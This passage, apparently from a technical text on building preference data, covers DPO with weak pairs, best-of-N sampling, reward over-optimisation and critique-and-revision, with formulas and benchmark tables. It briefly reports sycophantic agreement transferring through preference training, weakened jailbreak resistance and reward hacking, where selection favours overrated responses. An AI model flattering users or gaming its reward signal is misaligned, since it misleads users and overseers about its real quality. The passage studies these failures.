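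Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO training step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, which matches Kim and colleagues' result on missing responses. Taken literally, this theorem would rule out the result of the bold-section experiment, where the model trained on three-over-two pairs wrote 81 sections even though no response in those pairs had more than three.

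The proof makes the same assumption as Kim and colleagues' theorem, that training can change each response's probability separately. When responses share parameters, the change for a single prompt is closer to

change in f(x, y) ≈ −α × sum over y′ of K(y, y′) × g(x, y′)

where f(x, y) is log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], α is the step size, g(x, y′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to f(x, y′), and K(y, y′) measures how strongly training on y′ affects y. A missing response has g = 0, but it still moves if K links it to responses in the data. The theorem amounts to setting K to zero whenever y and y′ differ, so it doesn't show that missing responses stay where they are in a real model.

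Geng and colleagues' theory allows for generalisation. They study logistic regression, in which a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. They train a student model to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. On average, each step moves the student towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse one's. The difference between the two directions points partly towards the correct direction, even when both teachers are less accurate than the student.

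The teachers' errors also affect the student. Training helps, at least at first, if

(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × e

where a_c, a_r and a₀ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the correct direction, and e measures how far the difference in the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so e is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

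But the improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, and training indefinitely would lower it towards 57%. The theorem shows that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but it can't explain the six-point gain from the 3B-over-1.5B pairs.

### When the policy writes the rejected responses

The quality of the chosen responses matters much more when the current policy keeps supplying the rejected ones. For example, a team might pair a fixed set of human-written poems with new poems from the policy throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove that in this setting DPO becomes close to SFT on the chosen responses.

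Early in training, all pairs have a weight of about one half. If the rejected responses are samples from the policy itself, the terms that lower their log-probability then cancel on average, because the policy's probabilities must always add up to one. What remains, for small β, is

DPO gradient ≈ (β/2) × gradient of [SFT loss on chosen responses + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the best responses and DPO with fresh rejected responses gave similar results. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores were 35.8 and 37.6 with UltraFeedback, and 18.7 and 19.0 with Open Assistant 2.

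The formula for the trained policy shows where this kind of training ends. Replacing π_rejected with the policy itself and solving for π gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_chosen(y | x)^(1/(1+β)) × π₀(y | x)^(β/(1+β))

This is a blend of the chosen distribution and the reference policy, so the policy can no longer overshoot the chosen responses. If the reference policy obeys the rule half the time, β is 0.1, and 60% of the chosen poems obey the rule, the policy settles at 59.1%. It would reach 98.3% if the rejected poems were drawn once from the reference policy and never refreshed. If only 30% of the chosen poems obey the rule, the policy falls from 50% to about 32%. Weak chosen responses do harm in this setting, whereas Geng and colleagues' weak pairs worked because the rejected responses came from a fixed, weaker source.

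### Where each finding should hold

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. When Pan and colleagues raised the quality of the chosen responses from low to best on UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 10.7 points, but the average of their other four benchmarks rose by only 2.9. Geng and colleagues average AlpacaEval 2 with ten other benchmarks, which would hide much of such an effect. The choice of benchmark can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because their cheap pairs also scored higher than the original Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 vs. 32.8).

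The two groups also measured quality differently. Pan and colleagues' tiers rank responses against one another, while Geng and colleagues compare the model that wrote the chosen responses with the model being trained. Much of the gain from better chosen responses would fit Geng and colleagues' threshold if the low tier is worse than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own responses and the best tier is about as good or better. The small effect of widening the gap would also fit if even Pan and colleagues' narrow gaps were past the point where gains level off. Neither explanation is certain, because Pan and colleagues' gaps are on a different scale from GPT-4o's scores.

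Selection may also matter, because the best tier contains responses that a reward model scored above four others, while Geng and colleagues used a given model's responses without selecting among them. If the reward model and AlpacaEval 2's judge favour similar responses, selecting the reward model's top-scoring ones would raise AlpacaEval 2 scores more than it improves the model in general.

On this reading, chosen responses only need to be better than the rejected ones when they are roughly as good as the policy's own, the rejected ones come from a weaker source, and the team wants more of what distinguishes the chosen ones. Better chosen responses are worth paying for when the current ones are clearly worse than the policy's, when the policy keeps producing responses like the rejected ones, or when the team wants behaviour that neither response shows. They may also make other data more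 useful, since adding the policy's own responses helped Pan and colleagues' model more when the chosen responses were good.

Later work supports using weak pairs for reasoning tasks. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on pairs preferring a seven-billion-parameter model's solutions to a three-billion-parameter model's improved reasoning about as much as DPO on verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, DPO on pairs preferring Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's improved maths and code reasoning, while SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered every score. The Olmo team suspects that the model had already learned from better data, so the chosen responses offered nothing useful to imitate.

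A large gap doesn't guarantee a gain, however. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained 3.2 points on average from a mixed preference dataset, but under 0.2 from pairs that matched a response from Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. Across that paper's seven model pairs, exact matching against the correct answer could rank only about a fifth of the response pairs, mostly because both responses were wrong. For the rest, model size was the only basis for the label, with no check that the larger model's response was closer to the correct answer.

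Some failures come from training settings. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. At first, DPO on Olmo 3's pairs made the model less accurate. The developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts, which had changed the top expert for 54% of tokens during DPO. After that change, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

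A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from the gap between responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral data can pass on a tendency to agree with the user. Geng and colleagues found a similar problem with safety. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to the 1.5B model's cut the trained model's average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round its safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, but only to 79.1. The 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. The researchers suspect that labelling by model size favoured weaker jailbreak resistance, because the less resistant model supplied every chosen response.

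## How far does repeated sampling help?

The gains from repeated sampling come quickly over the first few dozen responses and slowly after that. With more samples, the reward model used to select the best response also becomes more likely to select one that it overrates.

In best-of-N sampling, a team draws N responses to a prompt independently, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It can then train the policy to imitate the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. Practitioners often call this rejection sampling, although the term has a slightly different meaning in statistics. For DPO, the team usually pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which serves as the rejected response.

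### What the best of N is worth

Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected reward of the best of N responses is

μ + σ × m(N), where m(N) = ∫ z × N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The integral covers every case in which one of the N responses lands at z and the other N − 1 land below it.

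| N | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating one new sample | KL divergence, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% | 2.05 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% | 2.93 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 99.5% | 4.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

Going from 5 samples to 50 adds 1.09 standard deviations. The next 150 samples add only about 0.5, and the 800 after that add another 0.5.

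The third column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If a team draws N responses and then one more, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best. The new response therefore beats all the others with probability 1/(N + 1), and the best of the original N beats the new one with probability N/(N + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-N can't exceed this win rate, as measured by the same reward that picks the winner.

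The last column shows how far best-of-N moves from the policy's ordinary behaviour. Take a response that scores higher than a share u of everything the policy writes. It wins only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). With 200 samples, the very best responses become almost 200 times as likely, and an average one almost never wins. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

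KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy can write only two responses, each half the time, then best-of-5 picks the better one 97% of the time and has a divergence of 0.55, while the formula gives 0.81. At N = 50, the true value has levelled off at 0.69, but the formula gives 2.93.

The formula is accurate when the policy rarely writes the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula's result is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million and N = 200, this bound is about 0.08.

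Best-of-N gains a lot of reward for a given divergence. When rewards are normally distributed, no policy at divergence K can gain more than σ√(2K). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this limit in its analysis. At N = 200, the limit is 2.93σ and best-of-N gains 2.75σ, but its weakness is the number of samples it needs to gain that much.

### Temperature and near-duplicates

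Here, σ is the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. Exact copies of a response add nothing, and near copies add little. If a policy writes 50 goldfish poems that differ by a word or two, their rewards are nearly equal, so the best is hardly better than the average.

Developers can increase the variety of samples by raising the sampling temperature. A language model writes one token at a time, and at temperature T the sampler raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. At T = 0.5 these become 98.8% and 1.2%, and at T = 1.5 they become 81% and 19%. As T approaches zero, every sample is the same.

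A higher temperature also produces more mistakes, so the best setting depends on N. Suppose raising the temperature increases the spread of rewards from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the mean by 0.3. The expected best of 5 falls from 1.16 to 1.10 because the lower mean outweighs the wider spread, but the expected best of 50 rises from 2.25 to 2.40.

Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 and excluded pairs of identical responses.

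### Which response to reject

Drawing more samples per prompt gives a better chosen response, but it also gives a worse rejected response if the rejected response is always the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how this affects DPO. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and sampled between 5 and 200 responses per UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8. They scored the responses with the ArmoRM reward model and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

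The first few samples helped a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.8% before training. DPO on pairs from two samples raised it to 31.9%, and using five samples raised it to 45.2%. The win rate was 46.9% with 20 samples, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other three models' win rates fluctuated or eventually declined.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses to each prompt from 200 samples: the lowest-scoring one, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. In most cases, the best pairing used a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below. This pairing gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, compared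 with 34.63% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean.

A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt on the same model shows more clearly what went wrong.

| Rejected response | Win rate with the highest-scoring response chosen | Win rate with the response at μ + 2σ chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
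| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues call the position two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) critical, but in the table, any rejected response between that point and the mean worked fairly well. Scores fell most when the rejected response was the very worst one or was almost as good as the chosen one. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

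The best results came from pairs whose rejected response scored one or two standard deviations below the mean reward. In those pairs, using the highest-scoring response as the preferred one worked no better than using a response two standard deviations above the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected highest score reaches that level with fewer than 30 samples.

It isn't clear why the worst responses do harm. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and DPO's training loss was lowest on pairs of the best and worst responses. Their mathematical argument is weaker, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the policy's own implicit rewards. It also approximates the expected maximum as σ√(2 log N), which gives 1.79σ at N = 5 instead of the true 1.16σ. A simpler possibility is that the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is often broken,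 for example cut off halfway, and that avoiding such rare failures doesn't improve ordinary responses.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all N samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but the expected minimum of five normal draws is only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and only about 11% of such minimums fall below μ − 2σ. The rule can still work because rejected responses near μ − σ did almost as well in the table as those near μ − 2σ.

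With this rule, all four models improved as N grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains were modest for the amount of sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 45.2% with ordinary five-sample pairs to 49.1% with 400 samples and a rejected response at μ − 2σ. Another team's DPO run on the same model reached 48.2% with five samples, so training settings may matter as much as the extra 395 responses. GSM8K accuracy was 76.9% with five samples and 77.3% with 200.

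### Why the winner is often overrated

A reward model's score is part quality and part error, and best-of-N sampling selects for both. Suppose the quality of a goldfish poem and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 5 poems then scores 1.64 above the mean on average, with quality and error contributing 0.82 each. The highest-scoring of 200 scores 3.88 above the mean, with each contributing 1.94. As N grows, the selected poem gets better, but its score also overstates its quality by more.

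In practice, more sampling can also lower quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they selected samples or trained a policy more heavily against an imitation, the original model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

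The problem also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. The win rates fitted a formula from the earlier work:

R = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data or, for DPO, on the experiment. When b is positive, R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls.

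*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If it rises and then falls, the best N is at the peak, which the paper calls the hacking threshold.

### How rare errors cause a decline

A reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still fail badly at large N. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is correct except on one kind of poem, which the policy writes 1% of the time and the model overrates by 0.5. Its root-mean-square error, ε, is only 0.05. The chance of drawing at least one such poem is 5% with 5 samples but 63% with 100, and best-of-N sampling selects that poem if its inflated score is the highest.

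Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this trade-off into a bound. They compare best-of-N with an ideal policy and ask how much true reward it loses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is

loss ≤ C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

C measures coverage, the average ratio of the ideal policy's probability for a response to the sampled policy's, taken over the ideal policy's responses. As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. The best N grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error ε to a tenth allows about 4.6 times as many samples.

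Whether best-of-N is the best way to use the samples depends on the task. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about √C × ε / 4. In some problems, best-of-N can't match that limit for any choice of N, because its loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, its loss would be about 0.046, compared with 0.01 if it shrank in proportion to ε.

The guarantee is much better when no single response has a probability ratio far above the average. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition. If the ideal policy writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampled policy does, every correct answer has a ratio of 1/p, where p is the sampled policy's success rate. Best-of-N is then close to optimal at an N somewhat above 1/p. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-N to do worse under finer standards, such as whether every step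 of a proof is correct.

### Where the turning point comes

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N on problems with right and wrong answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The outcome depends mostly on the average scores of the two groups when N is small, and on which group has more extreme scores when N is large.

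Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct responses, and μ_w and σ_w those for incorrect ones. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.4, N* is about 23. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, N* is about 270,000. A team would need to know the spreads very precisely to predict the turning point. The formula also ignores the success rate. When correct responses are rare, the incorrect ones have more chances to produce an extreme score, and the turning point comes sooner.

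Yano and colleagues tested their explanation on 2,878 problem-model pairs, using 10,000 responses per pair and scores from six reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, and this combination makes accuracy decline as more responses are sampled. Even where accuracy kept rising, it rose far more slowly than the chance that at least one sample was correct.

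The decline can be severe with a weak reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them using OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

### Rejection sampling and other safeguards

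Best-of-N always takes the top score, so a single overrated response can win outright. Rejection sampling in the statistical sense limits that advantage by accepting responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to pass. Huang and colleagues give each response y a weight

w(y) = max(0, (score − λ) / b)

where b controls how cautious the selection is, and λ is set so that the weights average 1. Each response passes with probability w(y) / w_max, where w_max is the weight of a perfect score. The method returns the first response that passes.

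If four poems have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and b = 0.2, the weights average 1 when λ is one-third, and a perfect score of 1 would have a weight of 3.33. The poems then pass with probabilities of 0%, 10%, 40% and 70%. The top poem is the most likely to be chosen, but it is no longer chosen every time. Drawing more samples can't lower the guarantee below a fixed level, because b alone sets the strength of selection.

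Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, drawing up to 8,192 samples per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
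| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Rejection sampling prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the stronger ones, even though the researchers had tuned b in its favour. Replacing the reward model had a much larger effect than changing the selection method. ArmoRM, which Xiao and colleagues also used, still picked good maths answers from thousands of samples. This fits their finding that the problem came mainly from the rejected responses.

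A second safeguard lowers the scores of unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, so they subtracted its error from the score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical response did better there, with 22.1% at N = 512. Using the OASST score evidently made selection worse on those tasks, and the penalty only partly offset this.

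A team can also stop sampling early. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores as they come in, assume the curve with the higher mean represents the correct responses, and estimate N* from the two curves without using labels. Sampling stops once the number of responses passes that estimate, with a minimum of 32. With a reward model prone to over-optimisation, the method beat ordinary best-of-N, using fewer samples, where accuracy would have declined with further sampling. It brought no gain where accuracy was still rising. The method assumes that responses are either right or wrong, so it may not carry over to qualities such as tone or helpfulness.

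### More samples need more labels

The reward model's accuracy depends on how many labels trained it, and those labels limit how many samples are worth drawing. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min{K, log(1 + 2aM)} )

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and a is the chance that a response is relevant to the current prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, stronger selection can't raise the limit.

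Suppose *a* is 1%. With 1,000 labels, the second term is 3.0, which best-of-N reaches at about 56 samples, and with 10,000 labels it is 5.3, reached at about 545 samples. The useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels, but the most a team can gain rises only from 2.5 to 3.3 standard deviations. No one has measured *a* for real prompts, so these figures show the rate of growth, but a team can't use them to choose N.

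The formula, which predicts growth with the square root of log M, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' experimental results. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. The formula held for best-of-N and another policy optimisation method, and with both clean and noisy labels. Since a model supplied the labels, the experiments can't show whether human judgements follow the same curve.

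### A pipeline from 2026

Recent work uses moderate values of N and puts more effort into scoring. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model that reads images and text. They wrote a checklist of essential and additional criteria for each prompt. An AI judge scored every response against the checklist three times, and they kept the median score on each criterion.

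A chosen response had to earn full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. A rejected response had to fail one essential criterion or earn only partial credit on at least two. From the pairs whose total scores differed enough, the researchers kept up to four with the widest gaps and used no response more than twice.

Whether DPO improved the model depended on the scoring. On three benchmarks of questions about diagrams, charts and other images, DPO on these pairs raised the model's average from 81.1 to 82.7. Training on pairs sampled in the same way but selected by final answer alone lowered the average to 75.8.

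They also removed individual rules and tested the results on a broader benchmark, where the full method scored 61.0. The score fell to 58.4 without the requirements on essential criteria and to 59.3 without the limit on reusing responses. Choosing pairs at random from those with a large enough gap gave 60.8, almost as good as taking the widest gaps. Wide gaps did no harm here, unlike in Xiao and colleagues' largest samples. One reason may be that the worst of 32 normal draws is only about two standard deviations below the mean.

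The pipeline discards any prompt that yields no valid pair, and filters of this kind remove hard prompts most often. If 10% of the responses to a prompt are good enough to be chosen, there is a 3% chance that none of the 32 samples will be good enough, but if only 1% are, the chance rises to 72%.

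## When does follow-up prompting get a better response?

Repeated sampling generates each response from scratch, so mistakes in one attempt don't inform the next. Follow-up prompting has the model revise an earlier response. It works best when first drafts usually have a fault that the model can find and fix. When most drafts are already good, or the model can't tell which ones are bad, revision can make responses worse overall.

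### Three procedures on one prompt

Suppose the policy still manages to start every sentence of its goldfish poem with "g" in only three of ten attempts, and the team wants to raise that rate.

The team can add guidance to the prompt before the policy answers, such as a principle ("follow every formatting rule exactly"), an extra constraint ("write only four sentences") or a hint ("first list ten words that start with g"). The policy still writes one poem, but the guidance makes it more likely to succeed.

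Critique and revision starts from a finished poem. Suppose its third sentence starts "In quiet circles". The team asks the policy to identify any sentence that breaks the rule, and the policy names the third. The team then asks for a rewrite, and the policy changes the opening to "Gliding in quiet circles". The improved poem takes three generations: the draft, the critique and the revision.

Repeatedly revising the best response so far also needs a reward model. The policy writes eight poems, the reward model picks the best, and the policy writes eight revisions of it. The highest-scoring of all 16 poems goes into the dataset or becomes the draft for another round. A bad revision does no harm unless the reward model overrates it, because the earlier poem is still a candidate.

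### Which prompt to store

A team can store a response with a different prompt from the one that produced it. If the hint about listing words improves a poem, the team can store the poem with the user's request alone. Training then makes the model more likely to write such poems without the hint, which users won't type.

A constraint that defines the task has to stay in the stored prompt. Lambert gives the example of a pair of poems, one written from a prompt that requires sentences to start with g and the other from a prompt without that rule. If the team stored the pair with only the prompt "Write me a short poem about a goldfish", the policy would learn to start sentences with g for users who never asked for it. Whether an instruction is guidance or a constraint depends on its purpose. "Be brief" is guidance if the developer wants brief answers for everyone, and a constraint if only some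 users ask for them.

A response can refer to guidance that was left out of the stored prompt. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a model for answers worth 10 out of 10, and some began with phrases such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer". They used pattern matching to remove those responses. A revision that begins "Here is the corrected poem" has the same problem, because the stored prompt contains no poem to correct.

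### Early work on critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used critique and revision to train a less harmful assistant. They started with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app. When the researchers asked what was harmful about this reply, the model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then rewrote the reply to advise against it. The researchers stored only the user's question and the rewritten reply.

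Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 prompts, with four rounds of revision each. Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful responses. Using more principles didn't raise harmlessness scores, but they expected it to make the revisions more varied.

With each revision, a reward model based on human labels gave a higher average score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later improvements were less obvious to readers. Bai and colleagues also warn that high reward-model scores are less trustworthy than low ones. A team that wants both helpfulness and harmlessness therefore has reason to stop after one or two revisions.

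Writing a critique before the revision raised harmlessness scores for smaller models but made little difference for large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. A team with a capable model could skip the critique and ask for the revision directly, saving one generation.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, applied a similar loop to seven tasks without training the model at all. The model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt. GPT-4's gains varied widely by task:

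| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue (share of comparisons won) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K maths | 92.9% | 93.1% |

A missing word is easier to spot than a mistake in a chain of reasoning. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of maths solutions was that everything looked good. The gain from follow-up prompting in maths rose to at least five points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

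Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases from the code and maths tasks in which the loop had failed. The feedback suggested an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model failed to carry it out. Most failures therefore came from poor critiques, whereas Bai and colleagues' large models revised well despite poor critiques. Removing harmful content may require less precise feedback than repairing a calculation.

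Madaan and colleagues also compared one refined ChatGPT output with four ordinary samples, and people preferred the refined output to all four. But the two methods didn't use equal computation, since four full rounds of refinement take nine generations: a draft, four critiques and four revisions.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), human annotators read a model's summary of a Reddit post and described its most important shortcoming. A version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions in response, and the same model selected the one that seemed to use the feedback best. Other readers then compared the revisions with the original summaries.

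| Revision | Preferred to the original | Fixes the main shortcoming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Half of the improvement over 50%, which would be a tie, came from asking for another version without giving any feedback. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 selected revisions, without the original summaries or the feedback. Readers preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, even though those summaries were generally better than the revisions. The difference is small. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model could imitate the revisions more closely than the human-written summaries, which would fit the general preference for on-policy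 data.

### Revising the best of several samples

Ye and Ng (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, combined revision with best-of-N sampling. With a budget of 16 responses per prompt, their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. A reward model scores them and keeps the best.
3. The policy may write a critique of that response.
4. The policy writes eight revisions of it.
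5. The reward model picks the highest-scoring of the 16 responses.

In the main comparison with random sampling, Ye and Ng skipped the critique and asked only for an improved answer. They selected responses with the ArmoRM reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Policy | One response | 16 random | 8 random + 8 revisions | 32 random | 16 random + 16 revisions |
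| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AlpacaEval 2* | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.10 | 23.90 | 27.19 | 24.85 | 27.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.90 | 31.00 | 35.05 | 32.94 | 36.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.61 | 55.07 | 58.40 | 57.61 | 59.85 |
| *Arena-Hard* | | | | | |
| Mistral Large | 70.4 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 46.9 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 65.4 |

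With the same number of responses, revision scored higher than random sampling in every comparison. For five of the six policies, 16 responses with revision also scored higher than 32 random ones. The exception was Qwen2-72B, which scored 62.1 with 16 responses and revision, and 63.9 with 32 random responses.

Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Two of the Arena-Hard leads at 16 responses are 0.3 points or less, while a win rate near 70% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points. On AlpacaEval 2 without the length adjustment, random sampling was slightly ahead for Gemma at 16 responses (44.51 to 43.86) and for Mistral-7B at 32 (20.61 to 20.03). The adjustment favours shorter responses, so the revised responses from these two models were probably shorter than the random ones, and added length is unlikely to explain their gains.

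The two methods can use different numbers of tokens even when they produce the same number of responses. If each response is 400 tokens long, both methods generate 6,400 tokens, but each of the eight revisions also has the 400-token draft in its prompt, which adds 3,200 input tokens in total. Because all eight revisions share the same prompt, a server can process it once and reuse the result. A written critique would add another generation. The second batch also can't start until the reward model has scored the first.

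Revisions can be worth writing even if they are no better on average than the draft they revise. Under the bell-curve model, the best of 8 samples is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 is 1.77. If revisions vary as much as fresh samples do, the best of eight revisions will match the best of 16 fresh samples once the revisions' average is about 0.34 standard deviations higher than that of fresh samples. The original eight samples can still be used if the revisions are worse. Ye and Ng found that revisions didn't consistently score higher than first attempts, but that the two sets together gave higher scores than either alone. For one model, Tulu-2-13B-DPO, the best revision beat the best first attempt less than half the time.

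Writing one response and spending the rest of the budget on revisions gave lower scores than an even split of the samples, because everything then depended on one draft. Improving the best response one revision at a time often did worse too. Four rounds were better than two with large budgets, but with 16 responses, more than two rounds didn't help. Written critiques helped only some of the nine models tested.

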